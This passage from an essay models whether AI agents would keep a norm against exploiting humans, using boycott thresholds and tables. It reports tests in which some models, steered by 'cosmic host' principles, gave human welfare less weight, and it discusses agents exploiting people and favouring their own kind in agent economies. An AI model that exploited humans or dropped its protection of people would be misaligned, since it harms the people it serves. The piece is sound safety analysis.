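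The critique's author had language models write two sets of guiding principles, one reflecting a 10% belief in the cosmic host and the other a 90% belief. The 90% set gave human welfare much less weight. The author then gave several models 30 moral dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly put human welfare first whichever principles it had, and GPT-5.1 generally put reducing suffering first. Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to steer towards the host's supposed wishes. These tests were preliminary, and newer models have replaced the ones used, but the results suggest that belief in wider norms could make an agent less protective of people.

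### How a costly norm can disappear

These arguments all concern what agents would gain as a group by keeping the norm. The norm could still disappear if agents that ignored it earned more, because other agents would copy them or operators would run more agents like them.

In a simple model of when this happens, a share x of agents follow the norm. They forgo a gain of h by not exploiting humans, and they refuse to trade with agents that do. An agent that can trade with everyone earns T. The model assumes that agents meet at random and always know who has exploited humans, that exploiters trade freely with one another, and that whichever kind of agent earns more becomes more common.

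Suppose that honouring agents can replace a rejected partner at once, while exploiters lose every trade that others refuse them. An honouring agent then earns T − h and an exploiter earns (1 − x)T. The honouring agent does better if

x > h/T.

If T is 10 and h is 2, the norm holds as long as more than 20% of agents honour it. The assumption favours the norm, because if exploiters could also replace lost partners at once, they would lose nothing from the boycott and would always earn more.

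If each refusal instead costs both sides the trade, an honouring agent earns only xT − h, and the condition becomes

x > 1/2 + h/(2T).

With the same numbers, the norm lasts only if more than 60% of agents honour it. At 55%, agents that honour it earn 3.5 and exploiters earn 4.5, so the norm declines even though most agents still follow it.

Agents won't always know who has exploited a human. If they know with probability q, the conditions become x > h/(qT) and x > 1/2 + h/(2qT). The table shows the share of agents that must honour the norm when T is 10 and h is 2.

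| Chance that a partner knows of the exploitation | Refusing costs nothing | Each refusal loses a trade |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 67% | 83% |
| 20% or less | The norm cannot hold | The norm cannot hold |

If every agent honours the norm at the start, the share honouring it is well above these thresholds whenever the norm can hold at all, so a lone exploiter would lose by breaking it. A large group of exploiters arriving at once is more dangerous. One popular new model, or one operator running many copies, could change the makeup of an agent market in days. If the share honouring the norm fell below the threshold, the norm would be difficult to restore. For example, if refusals lose trades and only 30% of agents honour the norm, those agents earn 1 each while exploiters earn 7.

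Keeping the norm also takes less sacrifice as agents deal less with people, because they pass up fewer opportunities. If h falls from 2 to 0.2, the threshold drops from 20% to 2% when agents lose nothing by refusing. It drops only from 60% to 51% when they lose trades by refusing, because most of their losses then come from the boycott itself.

### Agents that tolerate exploiters' partners

The boycott gives agents an incentive to treat humans well but still trade with everyone, including exploiters. Agents that do this give up h but lose no trades. The table shows what each kind of agent earns when refusals lose trades, everyone knows who the exploiters are, and no one penalises the tolerant agents.

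| Kind of agent | Earnings with 70% boycotting, 20% tolerant, 10% exploiting | Earnings with 15% boycotting, 75% tolerant, 10% exploiting |
|---|---|---|
| Honours the norm and boycotts exploiters | 7 | 7 |
| Honours the norm but trades with everyone | 8 | 8 |
| Exploits humans | 3 | 8.5 |

At first exploiters do badly, but agents that tolerate them earn more than agents that boycott them, so more agents become tolerant. Once fewer than 20% of agents are boycotting, exploiters earn the most, even though 90% of agents may still be treating humans well themselves.

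Agents can close this gap by also refusing to trade with anyone who trades with exploiters. If 70% of agents boycott, 20% are tolerant and 10% exploit, boycotting agents would earn 5, exploiters 3 and tolerant agents 1. The 60% threshold applies again, but each agent now has to know whom its partners trade with, and it gives up more trade. Current models may not be suited to this, since those Wei and colleagues tested disapproved of nearly every refusal to cooperate.

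The model leaves out losses agents might face for other reasons. If people refused to buy from exploiters, or agents took exploitation as a sign of bad character, exploiters would earn less and the thresholds would fall.

A legal register could make a boycott much easier to sustain. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes digital credentials that would record an agent's conduct and that regulators could revoke. It also mentions making it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. If agents that exploited people lost their registration, every law-abiding agent would stop trading with them at once, and any agent that continued would be breaking the law. This would work only as long as whoever ran the register kept counting harm to humans against an agent.

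### Separate and connected economies

Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy can be permeable, meaning that money, goods and problems pass easily between it and the human economy, or it can be largely sealed off. They expect a large and very permeable one to arise by accident rather than by design, because no single company or government controls how permeable it is.

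They see good reasons for some separation. In the 2010 "flash crash", automated trading set off a sudden collapse in share prices, and agents that negotiate faster than people can follow might cause something similar. Giving agents their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, could help contain the damage. They also point out that agents may learn to favour their own group without anyone intending it. The victims would be other agents in a sealed economy but could be people in a permeable one.

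However, separation would also strengthen the clear line that Grace and Hanson warn about. Agents with their own currency, courts and register could change the rules for humans without changing the rules they relied on among themselves. Agents would then have no reason to fear the precedent set by a fraud against a person. Fewer dealings with people would make the norm easier to keep, but agents would also see less of how others treated humans, and q might fall below the level at which the norm can hold.

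An agent economy completely separate from the human one is unlikely. Tomašev and colleagues argue that such an economy would be useless, since people want agents to book holidays, run laboratories and control machines. The practical choice is which connections to keep. Barriers that stopped financial panics from spreading between the two economies could still let people own property in the agents' economy and bring claims in the same courts as agents. If agents and people kept their savings in the same funds under the same rules, agents would find it harder to take people's savings without risking their own.
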